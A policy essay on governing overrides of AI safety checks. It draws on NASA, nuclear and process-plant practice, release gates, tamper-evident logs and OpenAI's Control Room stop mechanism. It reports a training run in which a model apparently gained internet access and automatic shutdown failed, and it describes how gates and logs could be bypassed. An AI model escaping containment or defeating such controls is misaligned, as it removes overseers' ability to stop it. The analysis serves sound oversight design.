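NASA had to reconsider who could waive technical requirements after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. In its report that August, the accident investigation board objected that the managers responsible for the shuttle's schedule and cost also controlled its technical requirements and decided when to waive them.

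The board would have kept waivers, but it recommended that an independent technical authority become "the sole waiver-granting authority for all technical standards". This authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. Managers working to a deadline would therefore need this authority's permission to depart from a standard.

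NASA built a more limited version. It first made its chief engineer the technical authority and gave senior engineers written warrants to act on his behalf. From about 2006 it moved to separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, funded independently of the programmes they check. A programme manager still formally accepts a risk, but needs the technical authorities to agree. If they refuse, the disagreement goes up the management chain, and NASA's administrator can settle it.

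In June 2006, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch the shuttle Discovery against the recommendations of the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety, who objected because foam might still break off from parts of the fuel tank. Griffin argued that waiting would create worse schedule pressure later. The two officials did not contest his decision further, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

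One safe flight is poor evidence that Griffin was right. But the public knew before the launch that two senior officials had objected, why they had objected and who had overruled them. OpenAI's framework does not guarantee that the public would learn any of this if the company's chief executive rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

AI companies would find it hard to copy NASA's arrangement in full. The shuttle programme had many written technical standards, so engineers could usually tell when they needed a waiver. An independent authority would have little to enforce at an AI company whose main standard is that risk be "sufficiently minimized". NASA was also a public agency and did not risk losing customers to another shuttle operator in the week of a launch.

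### The case for an independent veto

The Columbia board's reasoning applies to the chief executive who thinks his failed filter test is a false alarm. Someone whose pay and standing do not depend on the launch has less reason to judge the same six attacks harmless.

A veto also differs from the power to reverse a decision when nobody acts. A release that needs a second signature cannot go ahead while the signatory is absent or hesitant, but a release that the board can only reverse goes ahead even if the board does nothing. Reversal may also come too late. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not the answers the model has already given, and it cannot recall published model weights.

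AI companies already accept in their security rules that some actions should need approval from several people. OpenAI lists such approval among its protections for model weights, and Anthropic planned similar controls in 2024. An engineer at OpenAI may therefore need a colleague's approval to access the weights, even though the chief executive can release the finished model without anyone else's approval.

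The cost model used earlier for floors can also be used to roughly estimate the value of a veto. Suppose again that one failed check in five points to a real danger, that blocking a safe model costs $20 million, and that releasing a dangerous one does $200 million of harm. Suppose also that a chief executive under pressure overrides 60% of real alarms and 80% of false ones, while a calm independent authority would override 30% of real alarms and 80% of false ones. If both must agree to an override, and they judge each case independently, they override 18% of real alarms and 64% of false ones.

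| Who can override a failed check | Expected loss per failed check |
|---|---|
| Chief executive alone | $27.2 million |
| Independent authority alone | $15.2 million |
| Both must agree | $13.0 million |
| Nobody (a floor) | $16.0 million |

With these invented figures, requiring both to agree works best. If a dangerous release did less than about $107 million of harm, it would be better to leave the decision to the independent authority alone, as the Columbia board wanted. If it did more than about $284 million, a safety minimum that cannot be waived would be best.

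It is optimistic to assume that the chief executive and the authority judge independently, because they would read the same test report and might well miss the same flaw. In the extreme case, where the authority signs whatever the chief executive has signed, the second signature adds paperwork and the expected loss goes back to $27.2 million.

### The case for executive decision

One argument for leaving the decision with the chief executive is that somebody has to weigh all the consequences, including the harm that blocking a model can do. CNA reported that OpenAI said its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. A safety officer whose only job is to prevent misuse of the model might give little weight to the attacks that finding such flaws prevents.

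People would also blame a veto-holder for a disaster but seldom for a delay, which encourages refusal. If the independent authority in the calculation becomes timid and approves only 40% of safe models, without getting better at spotting dangerous ones, the expected loss when both must agree rises from $13.0 million to $18.1 million. That is a bigger loss than with a floor, but still smaller than when the decision is left to a chief executive under pressure.

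Deadlock is a more practical worry, and presumably the reason for OpenAI's remark about filibusters. A committee that can delay a decision indefinitely by failing to agree has a veto it never has to justify. In an emergency, such as a flaw in a model already in use, the delay could be dangerous. These are good reasons to limit the delay, which a company can do by setting a deadline. If the authority has not given a reasoned answer within, say, five working days, the question could go to the board. In the meantime, staff could still restrict or withdraw a model without anyone's permission.

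The best argument for letting one person decide is accountability. When two people must sign, each may rely on the other to have looked carefully, and after an accident each can blame the other. NASA's rules reduce this problem by having the technical authority agree that the risk is acceptable on technical grounds, while the manager accepts responsibility for taking it. Similarly, an AI company's safety officer could certify that the protections meet the written standard, and its chief executive could take responsibility for the decision to release.

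OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 show that executives sometimes stop work without being forced to by someone with a veto. But both pauses followed alarming discoveries about the company's own models, which made the case for stopping unusually strong. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of what happens when a safety group objects to a launch before anything has gone wrong.

On balance, a veto seems better for the few checks where a mistake could do severe and irreversible harm and the veto-holder has a definite written standard to apply. For other checks, a decision by one named executive who must record the reasons is probably good enough, and quicker.

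### How to tell whether a reviewer is independent

A veto gives little protection if the chief executive can replace whoever uses it. Whether the chief executive can put pressure on a reviewer depends largely on who appoints the reviewer, who can dismiss them, who controls the budget and what the reviewer's pay is tied to.

The appointment process gives OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group little independence from the company's leadership, which chooses the group's members and its chair. The chair makes any final decisions for the group. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed by the leadership, so it can replace a difficult member when their term ends instead of dismissing them. The leadership also decides the resources for carrying out the framework. The framework does not address members' pay, but members are leaders within the company, and any who own shares in it stand to gain from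 a successful launch.

Letting an executive choose the group's members may be acceptable if the group only gives advice, since he will listen more readily to people he chose. It would be a serious weakness if OpenAI gave the same group a veto.

The people who prepare the evidence need some independence too. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety.

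In both accounts, senior individuals are responsible for particular risks. Constantin is concerned that no single team now sees all the risks together. A shared boss could largely solve that problem. But assessors who work in teams that also build the models may depend for promotion on colleagues whose launch they could delay.

The board's Safety and Security Committee is better placed, because its members are directors and do not report to the chief executive. But they see only what management shows them or what they think to ask for, and they have limited time to read test reports. The committee would be much harder to bypass if it had a small staff of its own and was told of each failed check at the same time as the chief executive.

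Anthropic's Trust is further removed from the launch than OpenAI's advisory group, which is not independent in appointment or pay. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors, but the Trust has no stated power to block a release. At both companies, the most independent people do not make the release decision.

Outside evaluators could also provide independence. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They will get "deep access" to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. These agreements could give the board evidence that does not come from management, but ITPro does not mention any power for the evaluators to stop a run or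 a release.

It also matters who chooses the evaluators, because an evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on whoever awards it. OpenAI made its own agreements with these four evaluators, whereas Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the external reviewers of its Risk Reports. Anthropic's rule is therefore the better one to copy. It would protect reviewers more if the Trust or the board also set their fees and had sole power to end their contracts.

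## What an override record contains and where it goes

Even an independent reviewer can only judge what somebody has written down. A company that permits overrides therefore has to decide what each record must contain, when people must fill it in and who may read it.

### From failed check to finding

In the invented company, the filter stops 94 attacks on Tuesday, but the rules require 99. The test team logs this result immediately, before anyone asks for an exception. If the team logged a failed check only when someone requested an exception, the log would miss every failure that people ignored.

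The product lead then requests an override. She names the check, says what she wants to do despite the result, and proposes a compensating control. Someone else has to decide, in this case the chief executive. If he is the one pushing for the release, the request should go to someone he doesn't manage, such as the chair of the board's safety committee. The head of testing also sees the request and can write an objection before the decision.

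If the chief executive approves, the compensating control must be working before the release, and an engineer outside the product team confirms this. The company then notifies the test team, the misuse monitoring team and the board committee. The monitoring team especially needs to know which six attacks got through.

The permission expires on a fixed date. If the filter is still failing then, the company withdraws the model or someone makes a new request with new evidence. An extension should take at least as much effort as the original approval, because otherwise a three-week exception can easily become permanent.

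Finally, a reviewer who took no part in the decision examines the record, and her finding should lead to a change in either the rule or somebody's conduct. If the six attacks were harmless, the test may be counting the wrong things, and the company can consider amending the rule. If the chief executive misread the evidence, the board might require a second signature on his next override. If the filter has failed before three launches in a row, the likely remedy is to start work on it earlier.

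### The fields of a usable record

This is how the record for Thursday's release might look, with the purpose of each field.

| Field | Purpose | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Check and result | Shows how far the model missed | Filter test, 9 March: stopped 94 of 100 attacks, 99 required |
| Evidence seen | Separates what the approver knew from what emerged later | Transcripts of the six successful attacks; a staff biologist's two-page assessment. No repeat test |
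| Requester | Shows who wanted the exception | Product lead |
| Approver | Makes one person responsible, at a known time | Chief executive, 10 March, 16:40 |
| Dissent | Preserves objections in the objector's words | Head of testing: "The sixth attack corrected a real laboratory mistake. I would wait." |
| Reason | Gives the reviewer an argument to test | Five attacks produced only textbook material; the sixth took an expert nine hours |
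| Risk accepted | Gives the reviewer a forecast to score | 1 in 100 that the failure reflects a real danger; at most ten flagged biology conversations a week |
| Compensating control | Replaces some of the missing protection | Verified customers only; staff read flagged conversations daily. Security engineer confirmed both on 11 March, 08:15 |
| Expiry date | Ends the exception by default | 30 March, 17:00 |
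| Review date | Makes sure somebody looks back | 14 April, board safety committee |

A real record would give names as well as job titles, since people change jobs.

The list of evidence is easy to leave out, but it is hard to reconstruct later. Without it, an investigator can see how a decision turned out but can't tell whether it was reasonable. In this case the list also shows that nobody repeated the test, though doing so would have been an easy way to check whether the result of 94 was bad luck.

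An empty dissent field could mean either that everyone agreed or that nobody asked for objections. The company can avoid this ambiguity by naming the people who must comment and having each of them enter either an objection or "no objection". The approver should not be able to edit these entries.

The risk estimate must be a number, but estimates of rare disasters take a long time to test. Suppose the chief executive writes "1 in 100" on twenty overrides when the true figure is 1 in 20. There is still about a 36% chance that none of the twenty involves a real danger, and his estimates will then look fine. The entry therefore also includes a prediction of the number of flagged conversations, which the company can count within a week. If he predicted ten and there are forty, the reviewer knows by then that he misjudged how people use the model.

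### Emergency departures at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have had a rule for overrides since 1983. A plant's licence includes technical specifications, which set operating limits and state what safety equipment must be available. When the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed the rule, it described the change as a clarification of its existing regulations.

Section 50.54(x) of Title 10 of the federal regulations lets a nuclear plant take reasonable action that departs from its licence in an emergency, if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety. This applies only when no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. *Facility licensee requirements*, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies the same test to plants licensed under the newer Part 53.

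Under the next paragraph, 50.54(y), the approver must be at least a licensed senior operator, who is likely to be in the control room even at night. According to NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a proposed guidance note, the decision passes to more senior people if they are available, and they need not hold an operator's licence or get an operator's agreement. An industry template had required both the emergency director and a senior operator to agree, and the NRC replied that plants could do this but did not have to. Requiring both to agree seems wiser when there is time, since the most senior person present may not understand the reactor best.

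Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, plant staff must report the departure to the NRC as soon as practical, and no more than an hour after it happens. While the event lasts, they must also immediately report any worsening, the results of their assessments, how well their protective measures are working and anything about the plant's behaviour that they do not understand. If the NRC asks, they must keep a line open to it. The NRC wants prompt reports because it may have to act itself or answer public concern. A written report is due within 60 days.

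The NRC publishes many of the notifications it receives. Its *Event Notification Report for December 17, 2013* (2013) names the person who reported each event and the NRC officer who took the report, and gives the times and the regulation that required the report. One entry, on a matter a reactor supplier reported in September 2010, was still being updated more than three years later. It shows how a record can stay open until the matter is resolved, although this one did not involve an emergency departure.

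An AI company could copy this system's timing, with approval first, a short notice within the hour and a full account later. It could not use Section 50.54(x) to justify Thursday's release, because the rule permits departures that protect the public, and the chief executive wants to accept more risk to the public to meet a launch date. The closer AI equivalent is an engineer who skips a required test to fix a security hole that attackers are already using.

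Plant operators who want an exception for less urgent reasons generally have to ask first. For example, the Code of Federal Regulations requires them to get the NRC's authorisation before using an alternative to certain engineering codes. They must show that the alternative is acceptably safe, or that compliance would cause hardship without a compensating gain in safety.

Two other nuclear practices are worth copying. In its staff guidance, the NRC says it sometimes agrees not to enforce a licence condition for a specified period. The plant still violates its licence during that time, and the NRC still considers penalties for whatever caused the problem. An AI company could likewise approve an override and separately ask why the filter was not ready. The other practice is to require two separate judgements before waiving limits on working hours. Under the regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw,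 a manager must find that the waiver is necessary for safety or security, and a supervisor must assess the tired worker face to face. The person who needs the shift filled may therefore not be the only one to judge whether the worker is fit for it.

### Bypass permits in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries override safety devices more routinely. They use safety instrumented systems, which are sensors, controllers and valves that automatically shut a process down in conditions such as excessive pressure. Technicians sometimes have to disable one of these devices to test or repair it while the plant keeps running.

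The international standard for such systems is IEC 61511. Its clause 16.2.4, as quoted by the trade site Instrumentation Tools, lets a plant keep running with a device in bypass only if a hazards analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. The standard also requires a time limit. Marszal, in *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast*, stresses that the plant needs both, because a device cannot stay in bypass forever even with good compensating measures. Automation Forum's *IEC 61511 Safety Bypass and Override* covers the whole process from the risk assessment to the device's return to service, including the compensating measures and the expiry of the permission.

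For example, if technicians disable a tank's high-level alarm for four hours, the permit might require a named person to watch the level gauge and give that person authority to stop the pump. The permit would close only after somebody had reconnected and tested the alarm.

In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, treats this standard as relevant good practice when assessing whether a plant has complied with the law, according to its *Guidance for retrospective application*. Major-hazard sites must also produce a safety report, which, according to HSE's *Full assessment*, should show that the site has considered how operating its safety systems could itself start an accident. HSE's guidance for inspectors includes control over who can access the software functions.

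AI companies could learn most from the requirement to analyse the substitute before relying on it. The invented company's rule allows one attack in a hundred to succeed, and its filter lets through six. To keep expected harm at the level the rule permits, the substitute has to cut either the number of attempts or the share of successes that do any harm by five-sixths. Limiting access to verified customers might achieve that, but somebody should have to explain in the record why it would. The calculation is only a starting point, because it assumes that the test attacks resemble real ones and that all successes are equally harmful.

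A substitute, even a well-chosen one, matters more for an AI company than for a plant, because a plant can usually reconnect a sensor and be as safe as before.

### Counting the findings that leaders overrule

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a 2026 proposal, would apply some of these ideas to an AI company. Its author, who has left Google DeepMind, wrote it with Google in mind. It sets two standards for the company's work with military, intelligence and police agencies. Its AI may not select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack, and may not profile people from bulk data unless they are already identified subjects of an investigation or known parties to an armed conflict.

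A review body of seven staff would examine contracts that might breach either standard, normally within ten working days. It could find a contract non-compliant but could not block it. Only the chief scientist or the chief executive could then decide to go ahead, and they would have to answer the specific finding in writing. For a new contract, they would have to do this before the company proceeds. Another part of the proposal allows 30 days, presumably for contracts already running.

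If a majority of the body still disagrees, it can reply in writing. The finding, the explanation and the reply stay in a confidential permanent file. But once a year, all the company's AI staff learn how many findings its leaders overruled, how senior those leaders were and whether the body maintained its objection. Staff also learn how many contracts the body reviewed, because the number of overrides would mean little without it. The body counts each government agency and end user separately, so the company can't reduce the total by putting several uses into one contract.

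If at least six of the seven members maintain a finding, or five when it concerns the use of force, the file goes to a committee of the board, which does not have to act on it. The author included this step partly so that it could be conceded in negotiations. If a company accepted the proposal without it, the log might never reach anyone above the chief executive.

The company could still abolish the review body, but only after giving AI staff 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings. The body's only decision-making power is over the monitoring that detects breaches, which nobody may remove or alter without its approval.

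OpenAI's promises are for model releases rather than government contracts, but they cover much of the same ground.

| | OpenAI's published frameworks | The 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' view | Documents the advisory group's decision and reasoning | Written finding, with the materials and criteria behind it |
| Leader's reason | Records why it accepts the risk | Written answer to the specific finding |
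| Notice that a leader overruled reviewers | Not required | Counted every year |
| Expiry date | None | None, but the body reviews active contracts annually |
| Staff access | Summary of tests and recommendation, on request | Annual counts; status of a project for staff working on it |
| Board access | Committee can demand reports | Full file, after a large enough vote |
| Public access | Results and reasoning for major releases, with redactions | None |

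The public would learn more from OpenAI's system, but staff would learn more about overrides from the proposal. OpenAI also promises to track and investigate violations of its *Preparedness Framework*, but this doesn't cover overrides, because a chief executive who rejects the advisory group's recommendation has not violated the framework. To fix this, OpenAI would only need to add a line stating whether the final decision follows the group's recommendation, and count the cases where it doesn't.

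Neither arrangement sets an end date for exceptions, which is a basic requirement in process plants. OpenAI comes closest by recording which foreseeable changes would undermine its conclusion. An expiry date is safer because it does not depend on somebody noticing such a change.

### Who should read the record

The approver's peers, such as other executives and senior researchers, can best judge the technical argument, and can do so within days. For example, they may notice that an answer described as "textbook" contains a detail no textbook has. But an executive who expects to need an override next month has a reason to judge this one leniently.

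Staff as a whole are harder to win over with favours, and some of them know whether the written reason matches what happened. The 2026 proposal also gives some of them a way to respond. An employee working on a project can ask for its status and must get an answer within ten working days. If the answer is that a leader overruled a finding of non-compliance, the company may not require the employee to stay on the project to keep their job. A chief executive who expects to lose half the team this way has a practical reason to take the finding seriously. But the employee would not see the leader's explanation, so they might refuse work that the leader had good grounds to approve.

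Unlike staff, the board can reverse an override or replace the person who made it. To do this, it needs the full record early, including any dissent. A summary at the next month's meeting is enough to judge how the chief executive tends to use overrides, but it comes too late to stop a release due within days.

A regulator can compare override records across companies. It can learn little from one override of a biology test, but if four developers have all waived the same test, the test may be badly designed or the whole industry may be skimping on the same precaution. A regulator can also require companies to answer its questions, as the NRC does with its open telephone line.

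Publishing an override record makes it available to people outside the company who bear the risk, and to customers and independent researchers who can check the company's claims. It also changes what people write. An executive who knows that journalists will read his reasons is likely to have a lawyer and a press officer revise them, and the head of testing may soften her objection for fear of seeming disloyal.

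It therefore makes sense to give different readers different versions. The reviewer and the board committee could get the whole record immediately. All staff could get everything except dangerous details within a few days, much sooner than the proposal's annual report. The public could get the number of overrides, the checks involved and a short reason for each, delayed if necessary until the company has fixed the weakness. Someone other than the approver should prepare the shorter versions, and the reviewer should confirm that these versions are consistent with the full record.

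### Secrecy, lawsuits and urgent repairs

One objection is that a good record is dangerous to circulate. The transcripts of the six attacks are instructions for defeating the filter, and one of them contains useful biology. The company can keep such material in a separate file and refer to it in the record. The 2026 proposal has a similar arrangement for classified contracts. Two or three members with security clearance read the secret material and write an unclassified summary, which all seven members use to judge the case. The annual report includes the number of times secrecy prevented a full assessment. If that number keeps rising, staff can at least ask whether leaders are using secrecy to avoid scrutiny.

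Lawyers may also worry that people will write as little as they can, because an estimate of "1 in 100" signed by the chief executive could be used as evidence in a lawsuit if the model causes harm. The proposal tries to prevent this by having a company lawyer attend all the review body's deliberations. It says this makes the deliberations privileged, so a court could not force the company to disclose them. The company could still choose to disclose them to prove that it had been careful.

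This is probably too optimistic. American courts generally ask whether the purpose of a communication was to get legal advice, and a lawyer's presence is not enough to show that it was. A company that discloses the helpful parts of a privileged file may also have to disclose related parts that hurt it. Even if the privilege held, it would belong to the company and only its general counsel could waive it, which would make the file less useful to anyone outside.

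A record can also help in court. The proposal cites an appeals court's 2026 decision to uphold a $42 million verdict against a defence contractor, and argues that documented checks would help an AI company defend itself against a negligence claim. It acknowledges that no court has yet held an AI provider liable on a comparable theory. A log could also hurt the company's case, depending largely on what it shows, but the risk is lower if the overrides were reasonable. Some people will still write defensively, though this is harder when a form asks for specific facts, such as which transcripts the approver read, than when it has a blank box headed "reason".

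The complaint about paperwork is strongest when delay is dangerous. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in a released model, filling in ten fields and waiting out a comment period could do more harm than a hasty repair. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a fast track for rapidly developing risks. The Safety Advisory Group handles the report urgently, and its chair coordinates an immediate response with the company's leadership. The nuclear rule goes further by leaving almost all the writing until after the action. An AI company could let a senior engineer on duty approve an emergency repair aloud, then require a two-line notice from her within the hour and a complete record the next day.

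The short procedure should be available only for actions needed immediately to reduce a danger to the public. Without that limit, product teams would soon start using it for launches by claiming they were urgent.

For frequent small decisions, such as dismissing an alert about an AI agent's work, software can fill in most of the fields. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose journals that automatically record what an agent did, what information it used, which policy applied and when a person approved or overrode something. They illustrate the idea with an email agent but have not tested whether it makes agents safer. A person would still have to supply the reason and the estimate of risk.

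## Building floors and records into software

When the invented company releases its model, an engineer runs a program that copies the model to the computers that serve customers. The company can write this program so that it stops unless certain conditions are met. Engineers call such a condition a gate. Staff can't break a rule enforced by a gate just by forgetting or ignoring it, and would have to find a way round the gate.

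### From a written rule to a gate

The company needs a test report that a program can read to enforce the combined rule suggested earlier for the filter test, with a floor at 90 and logged overrides from 90 to 98. The report gives the name and version of the test, the score, the date and a *hash* of whatever the team tested. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

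The test team signs the report with a secret digital key. Anyone can check the signature, but only someone with the key can produce it.

When the engineer requests the release, the gate computes the hash of the model and filter she is about to release and looks for a signed report with the same hash. It checks that the report is recent and covers the current version of the test, and then reads the score. If the score is 99 or above, the release goes ahead. If it is from 90 to 98, the release also needs a signed override. If it is below 90, the gate blocks the release no matter who requests it.

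The hash ensures that the company releases the version it tested. It should cover the filter's settings as well as the model, because an engineer who loosens the filter after the test raises the risk without changing the model.

The gate can therefore verify that somebody with the test team's key signed a report giving this exact model a score of 94. It can't verify that the 100 attacks were a good test, or that the person who signed had read the results. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, suggest that developers could supply a test environment in which third parties can rerun the tests, and that laboratories could report how much the results vary between runs. The gate could then require a second signature from an outside laboratory that got a similar score. This would expose a faked or lucky result, but if the original attacks were too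 easy, a laboratory that used the same ones would get the same inflated score.

A gate on a training run works in much the same way, but it checks for an approved safety plan instead of a final test report because the finished model does not exist yet.

### Who can bypass three commercial products

Companies can already buy software that distinguishes floors from overrides, although its makers designed it for ordinary computing.

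HashiCorp's Sentinel checks proposed changes to a company's computer systems against rules written as code. The company gives each rule one of three levels. If a change fails an *advisory* rule, the user sees a warning and the change goes ahead. If it fails a *soft-mandatory* rule, it goes ahead only if somebody with permission overrides the rule. A change that fails a *hard-mandatory* rule cannot go ahead unless somebody removes or edits the rule. The invented company could write its filter rule as a hard-mandatory minimum of 90 and a soft-mandatory minimum of 99.

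Amazon's S3 Object Lock prevents people from deleting or overwriting a stored version of a file before a set date, so it is more useful for override records than for releases. In *governance mode*, users with a special permission can still delete the file early if they explicitly ask to bypass the lock. In *compliance mode*, nobody, including the account's owner, can delete the file early or shorten the lock period. The only way to destroy it early is to close the whole account.

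In compliance mode, if somebody pastes the transcript with the useful biology into an override record, the company can't remove it until the lock expires. That is another reason to keep such material in a separate file.

Google's Binary Authorization checks software before it runs on Google's cloud, and can require signed statements, for example that the software passed its tests. It also offers *break-glass access*, meaning emergency access that takes effect at once but triggers an alert and a later review. On Google's Kubernetes service, an engineer can add a break-glass label to a deployment to start the software even if it fails the policy. Google's audit log records this, but the customer has to set up the alert and the review.

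| Product and setting | Who can get past it | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, advisory | Anyone making the change | The failed check |
| Sentinel, soft-mandatory | Users with permission to override | The failed check and who overrode it |
| Sentinel, hard-mandatory | Nobody, unless someone who can edit policies changes the rule | The failed check |
| Object Lock, governance mode | Users with the bypass permission | The deletion, if the customer has switched on logging for individual files |
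| Object Lock, compliance mode | Nobody, short of closing the account | Not applicable while the lock lasts |
| Binary Authorization, break-glass | On Kubernetes, anyone allowed to deploy the software | The emergency deployment |

None of the three products forces the user to give a good reason. Google's Cloud Run service prompts engineers for a written justification when they make a break-glass deployment, but they can type "urgent" and proceed. Break-glass access that needs no second person is sensible when a shop's website fails overnight, but it would be reckless for releasing a model that has failed a safety test for biological risks.

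### Approval by two or more people

A gate can require signatures from two people before it acts. To avoid delays when somebody is ill, a company can name three people and accept signatures from any two. It can also split the signing key so that no one person holds a usable key. An administrator who disables the approval page then still can't produce a valid signature, and so can't release a model to customers if the computers serving them reject any model without one.

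Naming many possible approvers makes approval faster but a weaker check. Suppose an engineer makes an unjustified request and each colleague has a 10% chance of agreeing to it. If she must ask one particular colleague, her chance of approval is 10%. If she can ask five colleagues in turn and needs only one to agree, it rises to about 41%, and with twenty colleagues to about 88%. The gate can prevent this by assigning the approver and showing any earlier refusals to anyone who reviews the request later.

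The person who runs a job should not be able to edit the gate. Otherwise an engineer who can't get a second signature could change the required score from 99 to 94 and release the model without an override. HashiCorp's cloud service has one permission for overriding rules and another for editing them, so a company can give the two permissions to different people. Edits to the gate should need approval from someone in another department. A company could also delay edits that loosen a rule by a day, so that others can object, and let edits that tighten it take effect at once.

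### How a log can reveal tampering

A *tamper-evident log* is a record built so that people can detect later deletions or alterations. The simplest kind is a chain of hashes. The software computes the hash of each entry from the entry's text together with the hash of the entry before it:

*h*₄₁ = H(*h*₄₀, entry 41), then *h*₄₂ = H(*h*₄₁, entry 42), and so on,

where H is the function that computes the hash.

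Suppose the chief executive's override is entry 41 in a log of 60, and after an accident somebody deletes the head of testing's objection from that entry. The edited text no longer produces the stored hash, *h*₄₁. If they replace *h*₄₁, *h*₄₂ stops matching, because the software computed *h*₄₂ from the original *h*₄₁. To hide the edit, they have to recompute all twenty hashes from *h*₄₁ to *h*₆₀.

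A computer can do that in a fraction of a second, so the chain alone does not stop somebody who controls the whole log. His new chain will end in a different value from the original *h*₆₀, but this exposes him only if a person he can't influence already has the original value.

Checking one entry in a chain is slow, because the checker needs every later entry too. A *Merkle tree* makes this much quicker. With eight entries, the software hashes each one, then combines the hashes in pairs to get four new hashes, then two, then a single hash called the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company supplies three other hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The checker hashes entry 3, combines the result with these in order, and sees whether she gets the root.

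Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of *n* entries needs about log₂(*n*) hashes. For a million entries, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. The head of testing could keep such a proof for her own objection. If the company later denied that she had objected, she could use it to show an auditor who holds the root that her words were in the log, without either of them seeing anyone else's entry.

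A similar short proof can show that this month's log contains the whole of last month's, unchanged and in the same order.

### What the mathematics leaves unproven

These proofs apply only to entries that somebody has made. If the chief executive phones the engineer, who then releases the model without recording an override, every hash in the log will still match.

A company can reduce this problem by having the gate block any release that needs an override until it receives proof that the override is in the log. Staff who wanted to hide an override would then have to bypass the gate as well as the log. Web browsers already do something similar. Since 2018, Google's Chrome has rejected new website certificates, which confirm a site's identity, unless they come with evidence that they were submitted to public logs.

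Such a connection cannot show that the recorded reason is true. If the chief executive writes that five attacks produced only textbook material after reading the transcripts of just two, the log will still record his claim, and a reviewer has to check it against the transcripts.

### Why somebody outside should hold a copy

Someone the chief executive can't instruct or dismiss should hold the outside copy. If he can order the head of security to recompute the chain, he can probably also order her to replace her copy of the last hash. An audit firm, a regulator or the chair of the board's safety committee would be a better choice.

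Giving an outsider the latest hash takes almost no effort and reveals nothing useful about the log's contents, so secrecy is a poor reason to refuse. Sharing the hash also helps establish when entries were written. If an auditor receives it on 10 March, the company can later prove that the chief executive had written his risk estimate by that date, before the accident.

How often the company sends the hash also matters, because an administrator can still rewrite any entry added since the last hash was sent. Sending it before every release would protect the most important entries. If two outsiders receive hashes, they should occasionally compare them, since a dishonest company could keep two logs and show each outsider a different one.

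A hash can show that somebody altered the log, but it cannot restore deleted text. For that, the outsider needs a full copy, perhaps encrypted with a key that the board committee holds. Bisconti and Galisai want European standards to require unalterable logs for the safety-related functions of AI systems, with synchronised clocks, verified identities and tamper detection. They mean records of what an AI system did, but a company could store its override decisions the same way.

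### OpenAI's Control Room

The 35-second stop mentioned earlier is a gate that OpenAI built for its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published on 9 November 2026, describes a central system that tracks all the jobs in which its research models produce output, including training, evaluation and data processing.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room manages jobs' access to models. When a researcher starts a job, its code requests an identification number from Control Room. If the job uses a model as an agent, OpenAI requires a link to an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends its number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. After a stop order, Control Room marks the job as terminated and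 the engine refuses its requests.

The 35-second delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent answers that helps the system handle the volume of requests. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the rest of the job may keep running after a stop, but without any new output from the model.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers constantly change the code for their own jobs, while all model output passes through a few standard pieces of software. A careless or hurried team therefore can't disable the check by rewriting its experiment.

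Control Room is also "fail-closed", so if it breaks down, the engines refuse all requests until it works again. According to The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this already applied to research on frontier models in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. But a fault in this one service can halt all this research at once, which will tempt engineers to build a way round it.

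The September incident, in which a model in training got limited internet access, shows why OpenAI wanted a more reliable stop. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If Control Room had been working and the person had immediately ordered a stop, the run would have ended in about 19 minutes.

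The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job, and that decision can take much longer. In August, OpenAI introduced a rule for likely violations of critical security boundaries, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which is a good default because they pause when they are unsure. But the September run continued for five times the 30-minute limit after somebody saw the alert. If the rule covered that run, people either misjudged the alert or did not follow the rule, and a faster switch would not have helped until they acted. The Insider reports that the monitor, itself an AI model, can now send Control Room a stop order directly.

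Control Room can verify that a job has an approved safety case, but not that the case is sound. This limit also applies when a researcher restarts work that Control Room has terminated. The researcher could presumably register a new job, and the safeguard would then depend largely on who approves its safety case and whether that person knows about the earlier termination.

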